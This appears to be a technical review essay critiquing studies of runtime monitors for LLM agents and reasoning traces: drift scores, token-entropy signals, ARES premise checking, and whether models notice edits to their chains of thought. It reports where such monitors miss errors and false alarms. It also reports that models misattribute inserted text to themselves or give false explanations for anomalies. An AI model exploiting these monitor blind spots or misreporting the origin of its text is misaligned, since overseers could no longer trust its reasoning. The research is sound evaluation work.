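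The mean recovery time comes from an earlier paper, *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025), which adapted it from the repair times that engineers record for servers and measured it in seconds. The paper simulated 200 cycles of drift and recovery in an agent that retrieved news articles. The median recovery time was 6.21 seconds overall, and ranged from 4.46 seconds for retrying a tool to 12.22 seconds for asking a human. These times mostly reflect the delays that Or programmed for each action, and the paper describes the set-up as semi-simulated.

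One of the paper's conclusions also contradicts its own formulas. The paper says that with 6.73 seconds between faults, the agent spends about 8% of its time on corrective action. But that figure is 1 − 6.21/6.73, which the paper derives as a lower bound on the share of time spent running normally. The exact formula for that share gives 6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21), or 52%, so the agent would spend nearly half its time recovering.

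### A small example

Suppose the window is three steps, the threshold τ is 2.5 and κ is 0.85. Recovery then requires a drift score of at most 0.85 × 2.5 = 2.125. A disturbance affects the agent from step 5 through step 7.

| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Drift score | – | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

At step 5 the window contains 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, so the monitor does not detect drift. The score reaches 3 at step 6, and the monitor detects drift one step after the disturbance began. The energy is back to normal at step 8, but two of the three values in the window are still high. The score does not fall below 2.125 until step 9, so the recovery time is three steps.

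The averaging accounts for part of that time. The agent received normal evidence again two steps after detection, and the averaging window added a third step. A longer window would filter out a greater number of brief disturbances, but it would also take longer to detect a lasting one and longer to clear.

### An agent that receives the wrong passages

Or tested the framework by running his 30-step retrieval agent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one passage. A pretrained model converts each retrieved passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The agent's state is a vector of the same kind and doubles as the predicted evidence, so the innovation is the cosine distance between the two:

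νₜ = 1 − cos(x̂ₜ, yₜ)

From step 5 to the end of each episode, Or sent the retrieval tool a query from a different question, so the passages were still real and readable but concerned the wrong subject. He ran 120 such episodes, with a window of three steps and a threshold at the 95th percentile of the undisturbed values.

The paper doesn't describe a language model writing steps or answers. The agent, as far as the paper specifies it, is a vector that changes in response to retrieved passages. It is a testbed for studying stability, according to Or, who says he didn't optimise it for the task. The results concern how such a vector behaves when its input changes, and they don't show how a model responds to a false sentence in its own reasoning trace.

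One version of the agent has no recovery mechanism and keeps updating. The other has a controller that, once it detects drift, can switch to another way of retrieving evidence (tool fallback), change how strongly new evidence moves the state (gain modulation), or move back towards an earlier state (rollback). In Or's printed algorithm, the controller uses these measures once per drift event, at the step when it detects the drift.

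With the full controller, the monitor detected drift in 95 of 120 episodes (79.2%), on average 7.81 steps after the misrouting began. This is oddly late for a three-step window, which contains only misrouted evidence from the third step onwards. A constant jump in the innovation should trigger detection by then or not at all, so the later detections must depend on how the energy varied afterwards. The false-alarm rate for undisturbed episodes would help to interpret these later detections, but the paper does not give it.

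Or also writes that detection consistently came before the agent failed at its task. He reports no measure of task failure, so readers can't check this claim.

Recovery succeeded in 3% of the detected cases, which is about three episodes. With so few, the true rate could plausibly lie between 1% and 9%. The mean recovery time was 4.00 steps, with a spread reported as ±0.82 in the text and ±1.41 in the table. Recoveries of 3, 4 and 5 steps would produce ±0.82, and recoveries of 3, 3 and 6 steps would produce ±1.41. The mean excludes the nearly eight steps that passed before detection.

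### Removing parts of the controller

Next, Or switched off the controller's components one at a time. He also ran a test with delayed evidence. Recovery rates are shares of the detected episodes.

| Condition | Detection rate | Recovery rate | Mean recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery mechanism | 0.07 | 0.00 | – |
| Full controller | 0.79 | 0.03 | 4.00 ± 1.41 |
| Without rollback | 1.00 | 0.11 | 9.62 ± 7.75 |
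| Without gain modulation | 1.00 | 0.19 | 4.00 ± 0.00 |
| Without tool fallback | 0.78 | 0.00 | – |
| Delayed evidence | 0.79 | 0.12 | 6.47 ± 4.01 |

By the paper's own measure, two of the controller's three components, rollback and gain modulation, make recovery rarer. The full controller recovers three times, compared with about 13 times without rollback and about 23 without gain modulation. The difference between 3 and 23 is too large to attribute to chance.

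In Or's explanation, removing gain modulation lets the agent adapt aggressively, which produces more recoveries but undermines stability. His account of rollback is harder to follow, because he writes in the discussion that rollback makes recovery more frequent but also more variable, while in the table both increase when rollback is removed.

Reducing the gain can work well in ordinary filters. Gao, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Variable Gain Robust Estimation Algorithm Based on Quality Evaluation of Measurement Information*, do this for drones when satellite readings look abnormal, as part of a method that also changes how the filter corrects position and speed. In their simulations, the method improves position accuracy by more than 56% over three other filters, and accuracy quickly returns to normal after the fault ends. In Or's setup, the fault never ends, so wrong passages continue to arrive.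 A low gain protects the state from these passages but also keeps the state far from them, so the drift score stays high and the episode doesn't count as recovered.

Tool fallback is the only component whose removal eliminates recovery. From this, Or concludes that an agent can't recover from persistently wrong evidence by adjusting its internal state and must switch to a different source of evidence. This is plausible, although the comparison is between no recoveries and about three.

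The spread of zero without gain modulation is also peculiar, since it means that all of the roughly 23 recoveries took exactly four steps. Fallback probably restored suitable evidence at the same point each time, and the three-step window then took the same number of steps to clear. If so, the recovery time in this row depends more on the monitor's settings than on the agent.

### The unexplained detection rates

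A larger puzzle is that the share of episodes with at least one detection, shown in the first column of the table, ranges from 7% to 100% across the misrouting tests. It should be about equal in all of them because, according to the algorithm, rollback, gain modulation and fallback do nothing until the monitor detects drift. Until then, every version of the agent performs the same updates on the same kind of evidence.

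Or takes the 7% as confirmation that instability often goes unnoticed without explicit monitoring. But a lack of monitoring can't explain the figure, because he had to apply the monitor to that agent to get a detection rate.

Before its first detection, the agent with the full controller would adapt to the wrong passages as quickly as the agent without recovery. Fast adaptation that keeps the drift score too low to trigger detection therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference between them. Some components may have been active from the start, contrary to the algorithm. Perhaps Or calibrated the thresholds separately for each version, though he says that all of them used the same ones. The paper does not explain the difference. Until someone does, the 79% is weak evidence that the monitor works, because an unknown part of it may come from the controller.

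### Adapting to the wrong evidence

The paper's most useful observation is that the agent without recovery looks stable if judged by its drift score alone, even though it has moved away from the question. In Or's plots, the agent's innovation and drift score fall again after the misrouting begins, while its semantic drift becomes large. The scores fall because the state has moved towards the wrong passages, so each new one is less surprising.

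Although Or lists a nominal gain of 0.35, he never writes out the update rule. If each new state is 65% old state and 35% new passage, the contribution of everything before the misrouting shrinks to 0.65⁵ (12%) after five steps. About 3% would remain by the average time of detection.

The same thing happens to the robot if its position sensor suddenly starts reading three metres too far. The innovation jumps, the filter moves its estimate towards the new readings, and after a while the innovations are small again. The estimate is now wrong by three metres, but the innovations no longer reveal the error. Classical theory explains this by including a constant sensor error in the state. A robot at position 10 with an error of 0 then produces the same readings as a robot at position 7 with an error of 3. The difference between these two states never dies away, so the system isn't detectable.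 A second sensor would solve the problem, and tool fallback has a similar function in Or's agent.

This is a problem for the recovery measure, because recovery requires only that the drift score fall, and it can fall whether an agent returns to its task or settles into the wrong one. Measuring semantic drift could distinguish the two cases, but the criterion doesn't include it, and Or doesn't report it for each row of the table. Some of the additional recoveries without gain modulation may therefore be agents that adapted to the wrong subject, as his own explanation suggests.

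The agent without a recovery mechanism adapts the most, and the monitor detected drift in about eight of its episodes, yet none of them counts as recovered. Perhaps the software doesn't record recoveries for an agent that has no such mechanism.

From the plots, Or argues that the controller keeps semantic drift much lower even when recovery fails. If this holds up, it is a better argument for the controller than the 3% recovery rate. An agent that resists wrong evidence will keep registering a mismatch, so a high drift score is correct in that case.

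### A bound that every system meets

The formal definition of stability has a gap that appears as soon as one inserts the innovation from the experiment. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so νₜ lies between 0 and 2. Its square is at most 4, and therefore

eₜ ≤ 4/S

for every agent at every step. The drift score is an average of such energies and can't exceed 4/S either. Setting both B and B′ to 4/S satisfies the two conditions with probability 1, whatever the value of δ. The agent that follows the wrong passages to the end is runtime stable by this definition, and so is one that retrieves passages at random.

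Or's definition is weak because it requires only that "there exist constants", which lets anyone choose the bounds after seeing the data. Convergence in the Kalman filter requires the error to go to zero, so a filter whose error stays at three metres fails whatever constants are chosen. Or's definition becomes more informative if the experimenter fixes B, B′ and δ before the test. For example, he could have used the drift threshold as B′ and reported how many episodes stayed below it at each step. The paper gives percentiles for detection but no values for the constants in the definition.

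Even with fixed constants, the bound would limit the signal but not the error. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support* (2026), a paper on ship navigation, distinguishes accuracy, the size of the actual error, from integrity, the ability to give a timely and sufficiently cautious bound on that error. Or's conditions are closer in spirit to integrity, but they bound how much the evidence surprises the agent, and that surprise can be very small even when the agent has adapted to the wrong subject.

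### The filter as an abstraction

Or anticipates the objection that reasoning is nothing like a linear system with Gaussian noise. He replies that the filter is "a conceptual abstraction rather than a probabilistic model of reasoning" and that the framework does not require known covariances. He argues that it is useful because it separates prediction, innovation and correction, so that a monitor can track innovation and intervene in correction. He also acknowledges that he tested one kind of task with sustained mismatches, that semantic drift is only a proxy, and that real systems may supply noisier signals. Other definitions of innovation might suit other systems better.

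The reply is fair for the monitor, since anyone can compute a moving average and compare it with a threshold without assuming linearity. But the theorems that connect the innovation to the estimation error in filtering depend on the assumptions that Or drops. Without those theorems, whether a low drift score indicates sound reasoning has to be tested for each system and each choice of signal.

The pen example from the first section shows how much that choice affects the innovation. Suppose a model predicts that a calculator will return 12, and it returns 14. A monitor that subtracts numbers computes an innovation of 2. A monitor that compares embeddings would probably compute an innovation near zero, because "the pens cost 12 dollars" and "the pens cost 14 dollars" are nearly the same sentence. The passage about the Danube would trigger the embedding monitor immediately, although the passage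 contains nothing false.

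## Detectability of a deviation

Or's version of detectability concerns an outside monitor watching an agent. Language-model researchers also test the model itself, either by asking it which step of a trace is wrong or by changing its own trace and checking whether it detects the change. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. It may correct a false step without detecting that someone else wrote it, and a monitor may miss an error that the model would find if asked.

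### A signal from token probabilities

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, built a monitor that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to its next token. They recorded the 50 most probable tokens at each step t (a step here is a single token) and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. From the resulting distribution pₜ and the previous one they computed

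Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(x) ln pₜ(x) (entropy)

Dₜ = ½ KL(pₜ ‖ m) + ½ KL(pₜ₋₁ ‖ m) (Jensen–Shannon divergence)

Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ (instability)

where m is the average of the two distributions and KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)). Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and it grows as more tokens compete. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when they have no token in common. The score of a whole trace is the highest value of Iₜ in it.

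Suppose a model has written "the pens cost" and gives "12" almost all the probability, then writes "12" and gives "dollars" almost all the probability. Entropy is near zero at both steps, but the two distributions barely overlap, so D and I are both about 0.69. If the model had been split evenly between "12" and "14" at the first step, entropy would have added another 0.69, raising I to about 1.39.

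The divergence is close to its maximum in ordinary text, because the word that fits in one place rarely fits in the next. This probably explains why the peak divergence was nearly useless by itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping only 50 tokens may have compressed its range, but ordinary text would have much the same effect.

They used the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the score predicts wrong answers. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong trace has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. For example, suppose three wrong traces have scores of 2.4, 1.9 and 1.2, and two right ones have scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The wrong trace has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.

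On the first 300 questions of the GSM8K test set, the AUC was 0.68 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and between 0.66 and 0.74 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, depending on the temperature. The 0.74 has a wide 95% confidence interval (0.64 to 0.83) because Llama answered only about 28 questions correctly at that temperature. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.71 on the full test set. Llama-3.2-1B answered 43% of the full set correctly, compared with 9% to 12% of the first 300 questions. This difference in accuracy is too large for the choice of questions to explain, so the set-ups probably differed in some other way.

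Entropy accounts for nearly all of the combined signal's predictive power. For Llama, peak entropy alone gives an AUC of 0.650, compared with 0.657 for the combined signal and 0.511 for divergence. Because the signal depends mostly on the model's least certain moment, it seems very close to a confidence score, though Chen and colleagues say it is not one.

Such a monitor can't detect errors that the model makes confidently. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the AUC was 0.05, which means that correct traces almost always had higher instability peaks than wrong ones. Only about eight of the 300 answers were correct, and most of the errors came from traces with little instability. The experiment used unaltered traces, so it shows how well the signal predicts wrong answers but doesn't test its response to an inserted step. The answers were also short, limited to 128 tokens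 in the main runs.

### Early and late peaks

A long trace has more opportunities for a high peak than a short one, so if long traces are more often wrong, the score might just be measuring length. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the first 50 tokens. On the 300 questions, the AUC barely changed for Llama (0.665) but fell from 0.68 to 0.61 for Qwen. On the full test set, the AUC range dropped from 0.64–0.71 to 0.57–0.65. Length or later instability may account for part of the original figures, but the score from the first 50 tokens still has some predictive power.

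Traces with an earlier peak also ended in the right answer more often. Of 100 traces from Llama-3.2-1B, 57 peaked in the first quarter, and 46% of those ended in the right answer. The rate was 35% for the 29 traces that peaked in the second quarter and 14% for the 14 that peaked later, though this last rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two right answers. Chen and colleagues call early instability corrective and late instability destructive, since a model that becomes unstable early still has time to reach a sound solution.

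Chen and colleagues then looked at where the peak fell within the first 50 tokens, so that the result wouldn't depend on the trace's total length. Accuracy was 54% for peaks in the first quarter of this window, 47% in the second quarter and 28% in the second half. This comparison is more reliable because the last group contains 53 traces. Harder questions could still produce both later peaks and more errors, and they don't claim that the peak's position causes the outcome. Position within a fixed window is also more practical for a monitor, because a peak's relative position in the whole trace can't be calculated until the trace has ended.

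### Checking steps against verified premises

Another kind of monitor checks the content of the steps, but an error can make later steps look correct. In the pen problem, "The change is 20 − 14 = 6" follows from the false statement that the pens cost 14 dollars. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ARES, a method that judges each step using only premises that have already passed the check.

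ARES uses a language model to estimate the probability that a set of premises supports a statement. It starts with the facts in the question and estimates how well they support the first reasoning step. If the estimate is 0.8, ARES adds the step to the premises with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise leaves it out. It then does the same for the next step. ARES repeats this process many times, and the score of a step is its average support across these repetitions.

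If the model gives "4 × 3 = 14" a support of 0.1, the false step becomes a premise in about a tenth of the repetitions. The conclusion that the change is 6 dollars has full support in those repetitions and none in the rest, so its score is also about 0.1. A checker that used every earlier step as a premise would score the same conclusion at 1.

You et al. compared these approaches on four datasets. The table gives the macro-F1 scores, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are really wrong with the share of wrong steps that the method flags. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for sound steps.

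| Dataset | ARES | All earlier steps as premises | One judgement of the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees (artificial proofs) | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (recipes with missing ingredients or actions) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| PRMBench | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DeltaBench | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

ARES has a large advantage on the first two datasets, which You et al. built so that one missing premise would invalidate the steps after it. On artificial proofs of up to 50 steps, its score stays at 0.89 or higher, while the other methods fall to between 0.3 and 0.4. PRMBench and DeltaBench contain more natural reasoning, with fewer errors of this kind and incomplete labels for them. ARES does only about as well as the best alternative on these two datasets, and it falls behind simpler methods on both when the smaller Qwen3-4B is the judge.

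The guarantee in the paper's title is narrower than it sounds. For a trace of m steps, ARES needs

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

repetitions to estimate every score to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Ten steps with ε and δ both at 0.1 require 265 repetitions, though reusing earlier judgements saves most of the calls to the model. The formula only limits the error from sampling. If the underlying model wrongly believes that a false step follows, ARES will estimate that mistaken judgement very precisely. You and colleagues also chose the threshold for flagging a step using examples with known errors, which someone monitoring a new task may not have.

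A true step can also get a low score. The sentence about the Danube is true, but nothing in the question supports it, so ARES should flag it. This helps detect deviations. The ARES score also complements the token signal, which could easily be low for a false step that the model writes with confidence.

### Locating an error on request

Von Recum and colleagues used BIG-Bench Mistake to test whether models can find errors themselves. The benchmark is a set of reasoning traces, and the model has to identify the first wrong step in each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers, for some of the models they tested. In the "Brackets" task, each trace is an attempt to close a sequence of brackets in the right order.

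| Model | Arithmetic | Shuffled objects | Logical deduction | Brackets | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44 | 62 | 41 | 17 | 35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55 | 52 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 87 | 88 | 30 | 40 | 26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91 | 92 | 66 | 57 | 59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 76 | 83 | 57 | 15 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 76 | 84 | 77 | 38 | 51 |
| QwQ-32B | 90 | 95 | 67 | 67 | 53 |
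| o3 | 91 | 92 | 83 | 89 | 64 |

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are much better at this than GPT-4, an older model without such training, even though only GPT-4 was given worked examples in its prompt. But the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of reasoning. The two versions of Qwen3-30B are more comparable. The thinking version is 48 points better at word sorting, 23 at brackets and 20 at logical deduction, but the two are practically equal at arithmetic and shuffled objects.

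A model can recover from errors without being good at locating them. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B finds the first error in only 30% of the logical deduction traces and 40% of the bracket traces. Yet it nearly always recovered from a single false step in von Recum and colleagues' logic puzzles, which include both kinds of problem. It had already solved those puzzles once and could solve them again by recalculating, without working out which step was wrong.

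### Noticing that the trace has changed

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four large open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. They used graduate-level science questions, a mixed set of exam questions and 30 competition mathematics problems. Their six edits were

- inserting an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest
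- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the trace
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing all of the text given to the model
- replacing that text with another model's reasoning on the same problem.

In early tests without warning, the models didn't remark on anything odd, even when half the trace was missing or another model had written all of it. Napa and colleagues then told the models that someone might have edited their reasoning and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Half the traces were unaltered, so a model that always answers "no" is right 50% of the time.

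Accuracy was usually near or modestly above 50%, and often not statistically significantly different from chance. This was true for most models on the science and exam questions even after half the trace was deleted. Models did best on the inserted sentence about the rainforest. They did no better, and often worse, when they had to report a change while still reasoning.

Napa and colleagues also gave each model traces written by the other models. On the exam questions, the models detected changes in these traces about as well as in their own. This suggests that they rely on general signs of something being wrong and don't recognise their own way of reasoning.

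The successful detections fit this explanation. Kimi noticed a deletion because the reasoning went through the answer options one by one and jumped from G to I. Qwen identified a replaced trace because the trace attached the wrong letters to the options. The model that produced that trace may have seen the options in a different order, in which case the test setup caused the mismatch that Qwen noticed.

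In a separate test on the exam questions, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of change had been made to their trace and asked them to locate it. The models located between 42.5% (GPT-OSS) and 89.5% (Qwen) of the irrelevant insertions, but only a low single-digit percentage of the deletions and paraphrases. Von Recum and colleagues' classifiers recognised paraphrased prefixes almost perfectly from a model's activations. That study used other models and much longer paraphrases, so the difference between the two results does not directly measure what a model fails to report. Still, a model's activations may contain evidence of an edit that the model can't use when asked about it.

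The results for insertions depend heavily on how strange the inserted sentence is. When Napa and colleagues replaced the rainforest sentence with one that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning, accuracy in the yes-or-no test fell well below 50%. Missed insertions alone can't explain this, because a model that never flags a trace still scores 50%. Either the models flagged unaltered traces more often than altered ones, or the scoring program counted missing verdicts as errors.

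Napa and colleagues expected closed frontier models to be the best at this but couldn't insert text into their reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, partly got around the problem by opening a block labelled as thinking in the model's visible reply. They asked the model about simple preferences, such as independent or blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning in favour of the option it normally rejects. They then asked the model whether any of the earlier text had come from someone else.

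Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text. It never flagged unaltered text, so it must have detected about 35% of the insertions. With the most helpful form of the question, it detected 95%. That is much better than most of Napa and colleagues' results, but a preference that contradicts the model's own may be easier to notice than a change in a calculation.

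### Doubt after an edit

These results need not conflict with von Recum and colleagues' finding that models often express doubt right after an intervention, because the two studies measured different things. A model can express doubt about an incoherent step without recognising that somebody inserted it.

The wording of the reactions supports this. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B followed an inserted opening about bias in machine learning for a few sentences, then wrote, "I think I went a bit off track there." It noticed the digression and returned to the problem, but treated the digression as its own.

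The edits also differed in how easy they were to notice. Half a trace, or a competent trace by another model, can be coherent and may contain nothing that looks wrong, while a paragraph about the Civil War in the middle of an algebra problem is hard to overlook. The same contrast appears within Napa and colleagues' results, where the rainforest sentence was the easiest change to locate.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tests the distinction more directly. As 19 open-weight models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, and the models had to continue from the altered text. Depending on the model, they remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies. They said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of all replies.

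When Gemma 4 31B was answering a question about the capital of Australia, Cetoli replaced its "the" with "canoe", and the model wrote "Canoeberra" before correcting itself to "Canberra". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for a "rowboat" as if the mistake had been its own. Other replies attributed the error to a typing mistake or the user's question. Cetoli altered the answers rather than a reasoning trace, but these false explanations show that a model can detect an anomaly and still misidentify its origin.

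Cetoli also found that the next tokens of all 19 models became less predictable after a substitution. The size of this effect had little to do with how often a model commented. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest rise but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise a third as large and did so in 46%. The rises may be somewhat overstated, because he compared the eight tokens after each substitution with the average over an entire unaltered answer, and the word after "the" is often hard to predict anyway.

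A model may also return to its usual answer without identifying the foreign text. Wang and colleagues call this resistance, and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the insertions in its thinking. In 25% of cases it resisted but attributed the text to itself, and in 11% it flagged the text but followed it anyway. Across all their models and types of insertion, the correlation between detection and resistance was 0.08. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it resisted. Voiced doubt is therefore useful evidence that a model has reacted to a step, but a poor test of whether it knows the text was edited.

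### False alarms over a whole run

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything catches every deviation. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this on transcripts of programming tasks, where it nearly always denied having written the earlier text, including most of its own successful work. In another test, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an AI had misbehaved, but they couldn't measure its false alarms because they had no such transcripts written by Opus 4.5 itself.

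For a monitor that checks every step, the false-alarm rate should refer to the whole run. If each step has a probability α of causing a false alarm and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.05 and n = 25, this is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, so a threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step values would trigger an alarm in nearly three out of four undisturbed runs.

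Overlapping windows lower that figure. With a window of three steps, neighbouring drift scores share two of their three values, so false alarms tend to cluster and more runs have none. Suppose the energies of the individual steps are independent and each drift score has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. Among 25 consecutive scores, the 1st, 4th, 7th, ..., 25th have no steps in common. The probability that at least one of these nine scores exceeds the threshold is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, so the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole run lies between 37% and 72%.

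If Or's 95th percentile refers to individual drift scores, the false-alarm rate per run could be well above 5%, which would make his 79% detection rate much less impressive. His agent without a recovery mechanism triggered the monitor in only 7% of disturbed runs, which suggests a lower false-alarm rate, but confirming this would require undisturbed runs.

To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% per run over 25 independent steps, the rate per step would have to be about 0.2%. A simpler method, which doesn't assume independence, is to record the highest score in each of many undisturbed runs and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima. The undisturbed runs need to be as long as the monitored ones, because longer runs tend to have higher maxima.

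Chen and colleagues' score is the maximum over a trace, so thresholding it would directly give a rate per trace. They instead report the AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds and can make a weak detector look more useful than it is. If the scores of right and wrong traces followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.70 would catch only about 18% of wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

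## Bounded divergence and the choice of distance

Or's definition of runtime stability is easy to satisfy because anyone can choose its bounds after seeing the data. If "bounded" is to be a claim that can fail, an experimenter has to state in advance which run serves as the reference, how to measure the distance d from it, how much distance is acceptable (B) and how large a perturbation the claim covers (δ). Sampled runs vary, so the claim also needs a tolerated failure rate β:

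P(d(disturbed run, reference) ≤ B) ≥ 1 − β, for perturbations of size δ or less

*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) defines robustness for agents in much the same way, with lost performance as the distance. An agent is robust if perturbations of size δ or less have only a small probability of reducing its performance by more than a stated amount.

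### Five distances on the pen problem

In the pen problem, the second step of the trace is "So the pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars." The Jaccard distance, a simple token distance, is the share of distinct words and symbols in two texts that appear in only one of them. The paraphrase "Four pens at 3 dollars apiece come to 12 dollars" and the original have 15 distinct words and symbols between them and share four, so their distance is 1 − 4/15, or 0.73. Changing 12 to 14 makes the original step false, but the two versions share nine of 11, so their distance is 0.18. A limit of 0.5 would therefore reject the harmless paraphrase and accept the false step.

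The table compares five distances on these two changes and on a third case, in which a model misreads the price as 2 dollars and answers 12 both before and after a perturbation.

| Distance | Paraphrase, answer still 8 | 14 for 12, answer now 6 | Misread price, answer 12 both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Large | Small | Small |
| Meaning (embeddings) | Small | Small | Small |
| Hidden states | Can be large | Can be large | Usually small |
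| Final answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Length | Small | About 0 | About 0 |

Only the answer distance separates the first two cases, but it stays at zero until the end and then jumps to one. It also stays at zero if a model keeps the right answer while its written reasoning becomes inconsistent.

Trace length is a poor substitute for a distance between traces. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, inserting a random paragraph more than tripled the average trace length, yet most of the models still solved nearly all the mathematics problems.

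Hidden states are the vectors that a model computes at each layer, and the distance between them can show a change long before the answer changes. But *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports that two rewrites of a question can both displace the hidden states a lot even though only one changes the answer. Whether the answer changes depends partly on how far the right answer leads. A displacement that reduces the lead by 1 point changes the answer if the lead was 0.5 points, but not if it was 3. The paper uses this lead, the size of the incoming displacement and how strongly the layers amplify it to predict which answers will change.

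Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, also warn against relying on one measure. They tested small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with typing errors, altered words and other input changes, and found differences between perturbations that the output measures did not fully capture.

### Reference and limit

None of the distances in the table reveals the misread price, because the reference run contains the same mistake. The answer distance would be 1 if it were measured against the correct answer of 8.

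In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compare each agent with its own run on the original question, whether or not that run was right. They rewrote mathematics problems and questions about several documents, and counted how often ten models changed their final answer. Paraphrases and synonyms changed it more often than reordered sentences, new formatting or an irrelevant sentence did. The gap between the two groups was 19.7 percentage points after the rewrites were matched for size. Matching by edited characters, word overlap, embeddings or length gave gaps between 18.9 and 20.9 points, so the choice of distance hardly mattered here.

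The gap falls to 11.1 points without the Qwen models. A small Qwen model also wrote the paraphrases and a somewhat larger one checked their meaning, so some paraphrases may have changed the question.

Zhang and Guo also compared individual steps in 1,800 runs of another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The agent's first action stayed the same after a paraphrase or synonym change. But from the second step on, these changes made its written thoughts less similar to the original run's than changes in presentation did, by 5.6 to 10.5 points. They call this stealth divergence, and a monitor that checks only the first action would miss it. Some of the lost similarity may be harmless, since an agent that repeats the question's new wording will write different thoughts.

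They also counted how many consecutive steps after the first difference matched no later step of the original run. Paraphrases and synonyms added only 0.17 steps to this count.

The limit set on divergence matters as much as the reference it is measured against. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tests models on 100 school mathematics problems altered at five levels of severity. A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. A dash in place of a collapse point means that the model's accuracy never fell below that limit.

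| Change to the question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors | – | – | – | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Unneeded detail | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Because the limit is relative, it differs between models. o4-mini solves 98% of the original problems and counts as collapsed below 78%, while Phi-4-mini solves 72% and counts as collapsed below 58%. A relative limit makes sense for measuring what a perturbation does to each model, but a user who needs 75% accuracy would set a different one. The levels also aren't comparable across rows, because Golsefid grades most changes by the share of characters that differ, with separate bands for each kind of change, but grades conflicting instructions by how forceful they are.

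### Contraction and growth

A bound can also come from a theory of how deviations spread. Suppose a run starts at distance d₀ from the reference, and each step multiplies the distance by at most L and adds at most ε. Then

d₁ ≤ Ld₀ + ε

d₂ ≤ L²d₀ + Lε + ε

dₖ ≤ Lᵏd₀ + ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

If L is not 1, the sum in brackets equals (1 − Lᵏ)/(1 − L). As k grows, if L is below 1, the first term approaches zero and the bound approaches ε/(1 − L). If L is above 1, both terms can grow without limit.

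Take d₀ = 1 and ε = 0.02. With L = 0.9, the bound after 30 steps is 0.23, and it continues to fall towards 0.2. With L = 1, it is 1.6. With L = 1.1, the initial deviation alone can grow to 1.1³⁰ = 17.4, and the additions at each step raise the bound to 20.7. Even when L is only slightly above 1, the bound therefore becomes large over a long trace, although the actual deviation may be smaller.

The argument requires L to hold for every pair of states the runs might reach, but token choice makes this impossible under greedy decoding. Suppose "12" leads "14" by a tiny margin. A shift slightly larger than the margin reverses their order and changes the next token completely. Since the margin can be arbitrarily small, the ratio between the change in the text and the shift that caused it has no upper limit, so no finite L bounds it. Counting the changed token as part of ε would make ε as large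 as the distance between two different tokens, and ε/(1 − L) even larger.

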